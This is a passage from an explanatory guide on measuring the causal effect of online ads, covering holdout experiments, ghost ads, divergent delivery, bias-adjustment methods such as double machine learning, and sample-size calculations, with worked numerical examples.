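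For most of these advertisers, targeting likely buyers caused more additional sales than targeting likely clickers did. But clicks are also a proxy reward, and perhaps a worse one. The experiment did not include a system that optimized for lift, so it cannot show how many more sales such a system would have caused. It also measured the effect of one advertiser switching, not how ad prices would change if everyone did. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time.

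About 10% of campaigns would have gained customers by switching to clicks. The researchers suggest that purchase optimization was finding people who were already going to buy, while click optimization would have reached a wider range of people. An individual advertiser would have struggled to learn whether it was in this minority. In the purchase-optimized experiments, the median number of buyers was seven in the group eligible to see the ads and zero in the holdout. The researchers could estimate the spread of results only by pooling all the campaigns.

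### Reminders to students and offers to departing customers

Ad systems usually favor people with high baseline rates. Public programs and customer-retention teams often focus instead on the people most at risk of a bad outcome. Both approaches assume something about how baseline and lift are related.

Athey and colleagues tested the assumption with more than 53,000 community college students in New York City. US students must reapply for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 emailed and texted randomly chosen students to remind them to file by a priority deadline. The control group got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

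The researchers then asked who should get the reminders if a college could send them to only half its students. They used the 2017 data, in which half of the 25,167 students had been randomly assigned to receive reminders. To evaluate a rule for choosing students, they used the results of students whose treatment matched the rule, meaning those it would select who had received reminders and those it would pass over who had not. They always tested a rule on students whose data had not been used to build it.

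| Students who get the reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Half least likely to file anyway | less than a third |
| Random half | half |
| Half with the highest lift, according to a flexible model | about 68% |
| Half with the highest lift, according to the log-odds model | about 75% |

Sending reminders first to the students who seemed to need them most did worse than choosing students at random. The researchers think this happened because students who were unlikely to file were also unlikely to be swayed by a text message, while those close to filing needed only a reminder. For example, students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out responded less than enrolled students. Starting with the students most likely to file worked fairly well, and beat the flexible model when reminders went to a large share of students.

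The most successful rule used the log-odds model described earlier to give priority to students with intermediate baseline rates, for whom the model predicts the largest lifts. It beat the flexible model, which estimated lift from each student's characteristics without assuming a particular curve, although the uncertainty ranges overlap (67% to 84% and 60% to 77%, respectively). The simple curve probably helped because differences in lift were modest and hard to measure, while baseline rates were easy to predict. The researchers warn that the rule could do badly where lift does not follow the curve.

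Targeting by predicted outcomes has failed in customer retention. Companies often make special offers to the customers most likely to leave. According to Athey and colleagues, Eva Ascarza showed in 2018 that this does considerably worse than choosing customers by estimated lift, and later marketing studies found much the same. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that modeling negative effects is important in retention, since an offer can drive some customers away. A prediction of who will leave does not distinguish those customers from the ones an offer would keep.

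Frick, Belo and Telang found no sign that ads worked better on likely buyers in the retargeting campaign described in the previous section. Depending on the case, the best people to treat had high baseline rates, had middling ones, or could not be identified by baseline rate. A shop could guess which pattern applies to its own ads, but only random assignment would show whether the guess was right.

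### How analysts adjust the logs

A shop that knows it is reaching the right people still needs to know the size of the lift to decide how much to spend on them. Many advertisers try to estimate the lift from their logs, which requires removing the selection bias described earlier. One source of this bias is that people who spend more time online see more ads and also do more of everything else online, including shopping. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, call this activity bias.

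Activity bias can make a useless ad look effective. In an invented example, an audience has 10,000 heavy internet users, 2% of whom buy, and 10,000 light users, 0.5% of whom buy. The ad has no effect on anyone, but it reaches 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users.

| | Saw the ad | Bought | Did not see it | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 8,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Light users | 2,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 40 |
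| Total | 10,000 | 170 (1.7%) | 10,000 | 80 (0.8%) |

People who saw the ad bought more than twice as often as people who did not. Within each row, however, both groups bought at the same rate, so comparing similar people correctly shows that the ad had no effect.

Matching applies this idea to many characteristics at once. An analyst first estimates each person's propensity score, which is the chance that someone with those characteristics sees the ad. It is 0.8 for heavy users and 0.2 for light users. The analyst then groups people with similar scores, compares those who saw the ad with those who did not in each group, and averages the differences:

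$$\hat\tau=\sum_j \frac{N_{1j}}{N_1}\left(\bar Y_{1j}-\bar Y_{0j}\right)$$

Here *N*₁ is the number of people who saw the ad, *N*₁ⱼ is how many of them are in group *j*, and the two averages are the conversion rates in that group with and without the ad.

Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts each person's chance of converting without the ad. Write *e* for the propensity score, *g* for this second prediction, *Y* for whether the person converted, and *W* for whether the person saw the ad (1) or not (0). A standard form of the estimate is

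$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_i\left[W_i\,(Y_i-g_i)-(1-W_i)\,\frac{e_i}{1-e_i}\,(Y_i-g_i)\right].$$

The first term is the number of conversions above the model's prediction among people who saw the ad. The second subtracts the model's error among people who did not see it, giving more weight to those who resemble the people who did. Suppose the second model is poor and predicts a 1% chance of buying for everyone in the example. People who saw the ad bought 170 times instead of the predicted 100, an excess of 70. Among those who did not see it, heavy users bought 20 times more than predicted and light users 40 times less. The weights are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the correction is 20 × 4 − 40 × 0.25 = 70. Subtracting this from the excess of 70 again gives an estimated effect of zero. Analysts also train the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that a model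 does not make predictions about people whose data it has memorized.

Both methods assume that no unrecorded difference affects both who sees the ad and who buys. If the ad system favored heavy users who had been looking at running shoes that morning, and the log did not record this, both methods would credit the ad with those people's purchases. The methods also need chance to play some part in who sees the ad, so that there are similar people who did and did not see it to compare. This is common in online advertising. A person may go hiking out of reach of the internet, an advertiser may have used up its budget for the day, or someone may stop scrolling just before reaching the ad.

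### Adjusted logs against experiments at Facebook

Economists have worried for decades about methods that estimate effects without an experiment. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared such methods with a randomized experiment on job training, and many did not reproduce its result. Newer methods later succeeded on the same data, which gave advertisers some reason for hope. But that success may not carry over to advertising, where software chooses who sees an ad by predicting each person's behavior from detailed records. Job-training programs do not choose trainees this way.

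Gordon and colleagues tested the methods on 15 US campaigns that had run as randomized experiments on Facebook in 2015, with between 2 million and 140 million users each. After using the experiments to measure how much the ads had increased conversions, the researchers tried to estimate the increase without the control groups, using matching and regression to compare people who had seen the ads with people who had not. The adjusted estimates were usually too high and sometimes much too low. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used.

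They also calculated what kind of missing information could explain the errors. In some campaigns, it would have had to explain more than all the recorded characteristics combined.

The study covered only fifteen campaigns and did not include double machine learning. A 2023 follow-up by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, *Close Enough?*, applies that method to 663 large Facebook experiments, using more than 5,000 characteristics of users and campaigns. It covers outcomes at three stages on the way to a sale. The table gives lift as a percentage of the baseline rate and the typical gap between the experimental lift and the estimate from double machine learning, the better of the two methods tested.

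| Stage | Example | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | viewing a page | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle | adding an item to a cart | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Late | buying | 6% | 62 percentage points |

An error of 62 points would turn a lift of 6% into 68% or −56%. An advertiser could not correct this by dividing every estimate by a standard factor, because the size of the error varied widely between campaigns.

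A draft of the paper, by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), gives more detail, with slightly different medians. The experiments come from late 2019 and early 2020. The characteristics included people's past conversions and Facebook's own predictions of how likely they were to convert, which is more than advertisers can usually get. Estimates from double machine learning differed from the experimental results by a statistically significant amount about 75% of the time, so random error in the experiments does not account for the gaps.

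Adjustment still came closer to the experiment than a raw comparison did in roughly four cases out of five, and double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the cases. Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at new customers than in retargeting. They also did better when few people converted without the ad, which leaves fewer sales that could be wrongly credited to it. Even in these favorable cases, the average error stayed high.

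Gordon and colleagues describe this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Platforms do not usually keep the information used to decide each ad auction. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, and keeping this information would mean storing hundreds of data points for each one.

If this diagnosis is right, adjustment should work for someone who keeps the records. The draft cites one such case, from 2021, in which Tunuguntla built a bidding platform, recorded every bid, and estimated what would have happened if the bid had been zero. The estimate matched the result of a randomized experiment. This is encouraging for companies that run their own bidding software, but most advertisers buy through platforms whose auctions they cannot observe.

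### Estimates from total spending and total sales

Some advertisers avoid data about individuals by using marketing-mix models, which relate a company's weekly sales to its weekly spending on each type of advertising. These models have become more popular as privacy rules have made people harder to track. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (Heusch, 2026) describes their version of the selection problem. Companies advertise more when they expect to sell more, and automated bidding spends more when sales look likely. Spending and sales then rise together, even in weeks when the ads do little.

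Heusch, who writes from an address at the online fashion retailer Zalando, proposes using experiments that randomly divide a country into regions with and without a given type of ad. The model treats the effect of an ad as fading over several weeks. It replaces the spending *x* in week *t* with a weighted average of that week and the weeks before it:

$$x^*_t=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\alpha^{k}\,x_{t-k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\alpha^{k}}$$

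For example, with α = 0.5 and *L* = 3, this week's spending gets a weight of 4/7, last week's 2/7, and the week before that 1/7. Sales are then a constant β times *s* of this weighted average, where *s* is a curve that flattens as spending rises.

In each group of regions, sales equal the effect of the ads plus everything else, such as the season, prices and other advertising. After scaling the two groups to the same size, Heusch subtracts one from the other. Everything else is the same in both, apart from chance differences, so it drops out:

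$$y_t^{\text{ads}}-y_t^{\text{no ads}}=\beta\left[s(x_t^{*\,\text{ads}})-s(x_t^{*\,\text{no ads}})\right]+\text{noise}$$

Analysts usually reduce such an experiment to one number, the extra sales divided by the extra spending. Heusch instead uses the whole course of the experiment. If sales in the regions without ads fall slowly after the ads stop, past ads were still having an effect, so α is large. Experiments at different levels of spending show how quickly the curve flattens.

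In *MMM overstates paid search ROAS by 2.5 times, Zalando researcher finds*, Rijo (2026) describes Heusch's test of the method on simulated data in which the ads truly returned 4.20 in sales for each unit of spending. A standard marketing-mix model, with the usual adjustments for promotions and seasons, estimated a return of 10.61. It still estimated 8.41 when given the true values of the hidden factors that had driven both spending and sales, information no real company would have. The method based on four regional experiments estimated 4.14.

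The simulation shows that a competent model can be badly wrong, and that better records alone may not correct the error. The size of the error depends on how Heusch set up the simulated market, so the simulation does not show how wrong such models are at real companies. The experimental method also had an advantage it might lack in practice, because its equation is meant to match the way ads affect sales. Randomizing real regions balances other factors only on average, and a country may have few regions to divide.

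### When an experiment is needed

An advertiser should run an experiment when plausible values of the lift would lead to different decisions and no earlier random assignment covers the case.

Sometimes the logs are enough to rule out every value of the ads' effect that would change the decision. Suppose a shop assumes that its ads caused every purchase by people who saw them. If the total profit on those purchases still doesn't cover the cost of the ads, the shop can stop the campaign without a test, provided that its records include all the purchases. If a company sells a product only through a link in its ad, the baseline rate is zero and the ad caused every sale.

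An earlier experiment can also answer the question if it covered the same ads, similar people and the same outcome. Old results become less reliable as an optimizer retrains and moves to a different audience. Companies with many past experiments can try to use them to predict a new campaign's lift. A shop that only needs to decide whom to reach first can use predicted outcomes if the earlier experiment showed that they rank people in much the same order as lift does. To set a budget or a price per conversion, the shop also needs to know the size of the lift. If the only evidence compares people who happened to see the ads with people who did not, the shop should treat the result as a guess, however many characteristics the analyst adjusted for.

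Before the shop with the 80-dollar shoes ran its holdout, it knew that, at a gross margin of 50%, the ads had to cause 2,500 sales to break even. People who saw the ads had made 3,000 purchases, enough to cover the cost if the ads had caused them all. The last-click rule credited the ads with exactly 2,500. If even one of those sales would have happened anyway, and the ads caused none of the uncredited ones, the campaign was losing money. The shop could not tell from its logs whether this was the case.

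## Designing a randomized holdout

Before running a holdout, the shop must decide what to withhold, from whom and for how long, and which outcome to count. It also needs a way to account for the many people in both groups who would never have seen the ads anyway.

### What to withhold, from whom and for how long

Withholding one banner campaign measures what that campaign adds to the shop's other advertising, while withholding every ad measures the effect of all its advertising. Either way, held-out people should see whatever would have filled the space if the shop had not advertised, including ads from rivals. But Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, warn that a platform may fill the gap with ads from the same advertiser's other campaigns, so that held-out people see more of those than everyone else does. They suggest running one campaign at a time or aiming each campaign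 at different people.

The test should cover everyone the optimizer could normally show ads to. A holdout drawn only from newsletter subscribers shows only how ads affect subscribers. If the shop splits its own customer list and uploads half of it, a platform feature that adds "similar" people may put held-out customers back in the audience. Assigning people to the ad or holdout group after the platform's eligibility checks avoids this.

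*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta assigns users to groups. Meta's software gives each test a new random number, combines it with each user's ID, and puts the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number places the user in a bucket. For a 20% holdout, 20% of the buckets get no ads. Each user stays in one group for the whole test, and using a new random number for each test keeps the same people from being held out every time.

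The shop should keep counting purchases after the ads stop, because ads may only make people buy sooner. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) examined this possibility in 432 experiments on Google's display network. In a hypothetical case, ads produce 100 extra sales during a two-week campaign and 60 fewer in the following month. The net gain is 40, but a test that ended with the campaign would show a gain of 100. But longer tests also give people more time to change devices or delete the cookies that identify their browsers.

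### Counting outcomes the same way in both groups

The shop should count every purchase by everyone in the comparison, whether or not a rule credits it to an ad. Held-out people can't click ads they never see, so a last-click rule credits none of their purchases to the ads. In the shop's earlier test, that rule credited 2,500 purchases to the ads. Comparing only credited purchases, 2,500 against zero, would suggest that the ads caused all 2,500, when they caused 1,000.

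*Ghost Ads* describes an experiment that measured the outcome separately from the optimizer's score. An online sports retailer, which the paper calls Sportsing, paid for a retargeting campaign that optimized for purchases by people who had clicked an ad. The researchers evaluated the campaign by using tracking tags on the retailer's site to count purchases and visits in both the treatment and control groups, whether or not the person had clicked an ad.

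Even a count of all purchases can be biased if tracking works better in one group. Suppose the ads have no effect and each group makes 2,000 purchases. The platform recognizes 95% of buyers who could see the ads, because clicks carry an identifier, but only 80% of buyers in the holdout. It would record 1,900 purchases in the ad group and 1,600 in the holdout, and report 300 incremental sales.

The optimizer must not control how purchases are counted either. If its software can change which purchases count, it can raise the measured lift without raising sales. An optimizer that also handed out discounts could inflate the lift by denying them to held-out people, which would lower the baseline. The safest record is the shop's own order database, matched to the list of assignments after the test. Counting also has to start at the same point for both groups. Meta starts counting at each user's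 first opportunity to see the ad, whether or not the user is in the holdout.

### Placebo ads

Early online holdouts often showed held-out people an unrelated ad, usually for a charity. The advertiser booked both ads with the same settings, the platform recorded who saw each one, and the advertiser compared purchases by the two groups of viewers. The comparison left out people who saw neither ad.

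Showing charity ads to the control group as placebos costs money. Sportsing spent $30,500 on a campaign open to 70% of the people in its test, and Johnson and colleagues calculate that placebo ads for the other 30% would have raised the cost by 43%. A charity ad also takes space that a rival's ad might have filled, so the test doesn't measure any sales that the campaign protects from rivals.

The design assumes that the platform shows both ads to the same kinds of people. This assumption is reasonable if the platform ignores how people respond, but an optimizer learns who responds to each ad. In the paper's example, the luxury shoemaker Christian Louboutin runs a campaign with a sea turtle charity as the placebo. The optimizer shows the shoes to fashion readers and the turtles to nature readers. Fashion readers buy more Louboutin shoes even without ads, so the comparison exaggerates the campaign's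 effect.

The same problem can arise between ads for two charities. In 2018, Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz ran a recruitment experiment on Facebook with the City of Detroit (*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2024). Women made up 57.0% of the people who saw a placebo ad about school attendance, but 50.8% of those who saw one for a youth sports charity.

Google's partial solution was to make its software treat the advertiser's ad and the placebo as a single ad. This balanced the two audiences, but the result applied to a mixture of shoe lovers and nature lovers rather than the people a shoe campaign would normally reach.

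### Comparing everyone as assigned

In an intention-to-treat analysis, the advertiser randomly divides people into two groups, makes only one group eligible for the ads, and compares all purchases in the two groups, including those by people whom no ad would have reached. The advertiser doesn't need a placebo or need to know who would have seen the ad, and the optimizer can work normally. The comparison is unbiased as long as the assignment affects purchases only through the ads.

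Its weakness is that people the ads would never reach dilute the measured effect. In a hypothetical test, the shop assigns 100,000 people to each group, but its ads would reach only 10,000 people in each.

| | Ads allowed | Held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the ads would reach | 300 of 10,000 buy (3%) | 200 of 10,000 buy (2%) | 100 purchases (1 point) |
| People the ads would not reach | 900 of 90,000 buy (1%) | 900 of 90,000 buy (1%) | none |
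| Everyone | 1,200 of 100,000 buy (1.2%) | 1,100 of 100,000 buy (1.1%) | 100 purchases (0.1 points) |

The ads raise the conversion rate by 1 point among the people they reach, but by only 0.1 points in the whole group. Dividing 0.1 by the 10% of people reached gives the correct 1 point. In a real test, though, purchases in the two groups of 90,000 would also differ by chance. The standard error of the overall difference is about 48 purchases, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 194 extra purchases. If the shop could compare only the people in the top row, the standard error would fall to 22 and the interval would run from 57 to 143.

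A shop might try to avoid this by dropping unreached people from the first group alone. Comparing 3% with 1.1% would then give a lift of 1.9 points, almost double the true figure, because people the ads reach are more likely to buy even without seeing them. Unless the shop can identify the people in the holdout whom the ads would have reached, it has to keep everyone in both groups. Johnson and colleagues note that when the only available list is everyone who was online, a campaign may reach 3% of them or fewer.

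### Ghost ads and predicted ghost ads

A ghost ad is a log entry marking where a held-out person would have seen the ad. The platform creates it as follows:

1. When a held-out person opens a page, the platform simulates an auction that includes the advertiser's ad.
2. If the ad wins the simulation, the platform logs a ghost ad.
3. It runs the real auction without the advertiser's ad and shows the winner.
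4. The advertiser compares people who saw at least one of its ads with held-out people who have at least one ghost ad.

In the shop's example, this leaves only the top row of the table, so there is no dilution. The advertiser doesn't pay for placebo ads, and held-out people see the ads they would have seen if the shop had stopped advertising. But only the platform can create the log, and the method depends on the log marking the right people. The log can be wrong when another company decides whether an ad appears. A website may reject an ad because the bid is below a secret minimum, the site blocks that advertiser, or the format does not work in the person's browser. The platform would then log ghost ads for some held-out people who would never have seen the real ad.

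Predicted ghost ads correct for this by running the simulation in both groups before the real auction. The platform marks everyone for whom the ad wins the simulation, and the analyst compares marked people with marked people:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{E[Y\mid \text{marked, ads allowed}]-E[Y\mid \text{marked, held out}]}{P(\text{saw the ad}\mid \text{marked, ads allowed})}$$

If the simulation marks 10,000 people in each group, websites might reject the ad for 1,000 of those allowed to see it. A true lift of 1 percentage point among the other 9,000 then produces 90 extra purchases, which is a lift of 0.9 points across all 10,000. Dividing by 0.9, the share of marked people who saw the ad, gives the 1-point lift among viewers. Comparing the 9,000 viewers with all 10,000 marked people in the holdout would bring back selection bias, since the 1,000 may differ from the rest.

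Google used this method for Sportsing's two-week test in early 2014. About 99.9% of marked people in the group with ads saw a Sportsing ad. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw ads, but those people received only 0.2% of the ads shown. The campaign raised sales by an estimated $109,693, or 10.8% (standard error $31,799). An intention-to-treat analysis of the same experiment gave a compatible estimate of $265,165, but with about four times the uncertainty (standard error $131,540).

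Google took three years to build the system. The software has to treat both groups identically until the real auction, and engineers have to recheck this whenever they change the platform. Overlapping tests caused one early fault. If someone was in the holdout for an IKEA test but not for a Louboutin test, IKEA could win the simulated auction while Louboutin won the real one. The system would then fail to mark the person for Louboutin. Google fixed this by simulating a separate auction for each test.

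Meta's current holdouts, which it calls lift tests, work in a similar way. Its system runs the usual selection process for held-out users, removes the advertiser's ad just before display, and shows the next best ad. But according to Burtch and colleagues, Meta still uses an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all users who had an opportunity to see the ad rather than only those who would have seen it.

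### Regional experiments

An advertiser that can't withhold ads from individuals, as with billboards, can withhold them from whole regions. It might pair regions with similar past sales, randomly choose one region in each pair to go without ads, and compare total sales. This is an intention-to-treat comparison of regions instead of people. It can include purchases in physical shops and doesn't require tracking anyone.

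In a regional holdout, the advertiser loses the sales that ads would have caused in the regions where they don't run. It also needs to spend enough in the other regions for the effect to be detectable. Johnson and colleagues make this point about intention-to-treat studies of search ads, citing regional experiments by Thomas Blake and colleagues and by Kirthi Kalyanam and colleagues.

The design assumes that, apart from chance, sales in the two sets of regions would have followed the same course without the test. With few regions, chance can hide the ads' effect. Suppose the shop has ten regions with ads and ten without, and that local events such as bad weather or a rival's sale typically move a region's sales by 5%. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.2%, so the shop could easily miss a real effect of 3%. More customers per region would not help, because a local event affects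 all the customers in a region at once.

### Randomizing people or single bids

An advertiser with its own bidding software can also randomize each bid, having the software skip a random subset of the auctions it would have entered. For training a bidder, Lewis and Wong, who worked on such software at Netflix, generally prefer this to randomizing people.

Their main reason is that randomized groups of people become less comparable as the optimizer reacts to them. Suppose it stops bidding after showing someone three ads. A held-out person never reaches that limit, so their ghost log keeps growing. Comparing people who saw three ads with people who have three ghost ads would then be misleading. Comparing everyone from the first ghost ad onward is still valid, because the system has treated both groups alike up to that point. If the bidder flips a new coin for each auction, it does so after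 taking the person's history into account, so its reactions do not bias the comparison.

The drawback of randomizing each ad separately is that most people still see some ads. If an optimizer would normally show each person 20 ads in a month, flipping a coin for each ad leaves about 96% of people with between 6 and 14 ads, and fewer than one in a million with none. If each ad affects people for weeks, the test can show whether a few more ads increase sales, but it includes almost no one who shows how people behave without ads. The analyst also needs a model of how each ad's effect fades. Randomizing people is usually a better way to measure what an entire campaign achieved.

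### Contamination between groups

If people in the holdout see the ads anyway, the test underestimates the ads' effect. When a fifth of the holdout sees as many ads as people outside it, a true lift of 1 point appears as 0.8 points.

This often happens because the system recognizes devices rather than people. In the worst case, someone sees every ad on a phone and buys everything on a laptop, and the system assigns the two devices to groups separately. The laptop's group is then unrelated to whether the person saw the ads, so the test finds no effect however well they work. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues treat Sportsing's results as lower bounds. Johnson (2023), in *Inferno*, a guide to experiments with display ads, lists this among the field's newer problems. Assigning logged-in accounts instead of devices helps, though some people have several accounts.

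People also influence each other. One member of a household may see an ad for a mattress that another member, in the holdout group, then orders. Assigning whole households to one group prevents this but requires data on who lives together. Assigning whole regions addresses both the device and household problems, but people still commute and shop across the boundaries. Leaving border areas out of the analysis reduces that problem but leaves less data.

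Contamination can also make ads look more effective. If the shop holds out half its audience without cutting the budget, the optimizer may spend the spare money on the other half. Those people then see more ads than they would in an ordinary campaign, so the measured lift is too high. The shop should reduce the budget in proportion to the audience.

### Checking the assignment

Before looking at the results, the shop should check the groups' sizes. Sportsing planned to allow ads for 70% of people, and 396,793 of the 566,377 marked people, or 70.06%, were in that group. Chance easily explains the difference. With this many people, a share of 71% would be about 16 standard errors from the plan. The likely cause would be software that had lost people from one group or put them in the wrong one.

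The shop should then compare the groups on things that the ads could not have changed. In Sportsing's test, the groups had similar locations and similar purchases in the 30 days before the campaign. The first marked ad also appeared on similar websites and formats. Later ads differed, as the researchers expected, because the campaign stopped showing ads to people who had bought something.

Out of 100 such comparisons, about five will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Many more than that would suggest a fault. The shop should find the cause and rerun the test, because adjusting the data would leave it with the problems of estimating lift from logs.

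### Why an A/B test of two ads is not a holdout

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which randomly divide people between two ads or two versions of a campaign. No one goes without ads, so the test does not measure the baseline. If ad A is followed by 60 purchases and ad B by 40, the shop cannot tell how many of those purchases would have happened anyway. Meta's A/B tests also count only attributed conversions, while its lift tests count all conversions. An A/B test can therefore favor the version that is better at finding people who were already going to buy.

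A second problem affects even the comparison between the two ads. After people are randomly assigned an ad they can see, the delivery algorithm selects which of them see it. It favors people likely to respond to that ad, so the two audiences may differ. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz show that it can reverse the result. In their invented example, an advertiser tests an ad based on words against one based on numbers, with an audience of "poets" and "quants".

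| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among poets | 12 points | 8 points |
| Lift among quants | 31 points | 29 points |
| Share of quants among people who see it | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift | 20 points | 24 points |

The words ad works better on both kinds of people, but the numbers ad appears to win because the algorithm shows it mostly to quants, who respond more to either ad. A holdout for each ad would correctly measure that ad's lift among the people who see it, but the difference between the two lifts would still depend partly on who sees each ad.

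According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz object to people presenting A/B test results as if they came from balanced experiments, but not to all use of the tests.

Burtch and colleagues measured divergent delivery on a much larger scale, using tests that ran on Meta's platforms in spring 2025. They compared the groups in each test on 86 user characteristics, 72 of which were numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize each user for ad targeting. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees who own stock in the company, and a fourth works there part-time.

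| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Differences significant at the 5% level | 5% | 25% |
| Differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations | 0.16% | 22% |

The two groups in the lift tests are no more imbalanced than chance would produce, which is good evidence that Meta's random assignment works. Outsiders cannot repeat this check because Meta shows advertisers only the age and gender of their audiences. Balanced groups do not prove that Meta records purchases equally well in both.

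The 22% figure for A/B tests probably includes some noise. The smallest tests had only 30 sampled ad showings per version, and at that size chance would produce a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations about 44% of the time. The significance tests account for sample size, and they still showed five times as many differences as chance would produce. Many of the A/B tests were also designed to compare different audiences or budgets.

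Meta's researchers regard divergent delivery as intentional, since it shows advertisers how each version would perform in normal use. They disagree with critics who say an A/B test can never isolate the effect of an ad's content. They recommend giving both versions the same audience, budget, bids, schedule and placement, and aiming to reach many people rather than to get purchases. Only three tests in the main sample met their strictest criteria, which also required still images and about one showing per person. They found no evidence of imbalance in those three or in 17 older tests. But this approach switches off much of the optimization, so it suits comparing ad wording better than checking an optimizer that is set to maximize purchases.

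Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, try to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the ad itself while the algorithm is running. They add a third group that sees the original ad while the algorithm receives the targeting information for the new one. Comparing this group with the group that gets the original ad and its own targeting information shows the effect of the algorithm, and comparing it with the group that gets the new ad shows the effect of what people see.

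A test of this design on Meta used text aimed at women. The algorithm's response raised the share of ad showings that went to women by 2.07 percentage points, while the visible text lowered it by 0.68 points. An ordinary A/B test would have shown only the net increase of 1.39 points. All three groups see ads, so this design cannot measure lift either.

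## How large the holdout must be and what it costs

Even a well-designed holdout can be too small to show whether the ads work. The number of people it needs depends mostly on the size of the lift the shop wants to detect. The shop can calculate that number before the test starts, then compare the cost of the test with the money the result might save.

### How many people a test needs

To compare two conversion rates using groups of equal size, statisticians use this formula:

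$$n=\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p*₀ is the baseline conversion rate and *p*₁ is the rate with ads. Each *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is highest when the rate is 50%. The denominator is the square of the lift, so halving the lift roughly quadruples the number of people needed in each group.

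The two *z* values depend on how much risk of error the shop accepts. The significance level, α, is the chance of reporting a difference when the ads do nothing. At the usual 5%, *z* is 1.96, so the measured lift must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting the lift if it is real. For 80% power, the true lift must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The two *z* values add up to 2.8, and the square of that sum is about 7.85.

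In the earlier invented example, ads raised the conversion rate from 20% to 21% among loyal customers and from 4% to 8% among browsers. For loyal customers, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1659) ÷ 0.01², or about 25,600 people per group. For browsers, it gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.04², or about 550. Loyal customers need larger groups because their lift is a quarter as large, which multiplies the required size by 16, and their variance is about three times as high.

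The effect of ads can therefore be hardest to measure among the people an optimizer favors. While the optimizer was dividing its ads evenly between the two groups, the shop could have measured the lift with about 2,900 people per group. Once all the ads went to loyal customers, it needed nearly nine times as many.

If an ad raises everyone's chance of buying by a tenth, its effect is easier to detect among likely buyers, because their chance rises by more percentage points. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 14,700 people per group, while detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% takes about 80,700.

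The shop may also need fewer people if it tests whether the ads break even, which is more useful to know than whether the lift is zero. Suppose each sale earns it 40 dollars in gross profit. At 10 dollars per attributed conversion, ads for loyal customers cost 2.10 dollars a person, so they have to cause 5.25 points of the 21% conversion rate to break even. The true lift of 1 point is 4.25 points short of that, and a test can detect a gap of that size with about 1,400 people per group. The shop would learn that the ads lose money, but not whether they have any effect.

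### Holding out a smaller share

Few advertisers want to withhold ads from half their audience. If the shop holds out a share *h* of everyone in the test, the total number of people it needs is

$$N=\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\,\frac{\dfrac{p_0(1-p_0)}{h}+\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{1-h}}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For loyal customers, with the same significance level and power as before, this gives:

| Share held out | People in the test | People held out | Conversions forgone |
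|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51,200 | 25,600 | 256 |
| 20% | 79,100 | 15,800 | 158 |
| 10% | 140,000 | 14,000 | 140 |
| 5% | 265,000 | 13,200 | 132 |

Reducing the holdout from 50% to 20% of the test saves 98 conversions but adds about 28,000 people to the test. Reducing it from 10% to 5% saves only 8 conversions and adds 125,000 people. The shop has to hold out about 12,600 people to measure the baseline rate precisely enough, however many people see the ads.

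If the shop can reach only 51,200 loyal customers and holds out 10% of them, it can reliably detect only a lift of about 1.7 points or more.

### Why advertising returns are hard to measure

The holdout must be larger when the outcome is revenue, because a few people spend a lot and most spend nothing. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments with US retailers and brokerages that had spent 2.8 million dollars on digital ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide.

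Their earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a campaign based on median figures from the retailers. The ads cost 14 cents per person. The average person spends 7 dollars at the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation is 75 dollars. With a gross margin of 50%, the ads have to add 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return. For revenue, the sample-size formula becomes

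$$n=\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\,\frac{2s^2}{d^2},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to detect. Detecting 35 cents takes about 720,000 people per group. Telling a 10% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of 2.8 cents, which takes about 113 million.

Lewis and Rao then checked which questions each experiment could have answered. A return of −100% means the ads had no effect, and 0% means they broke even.

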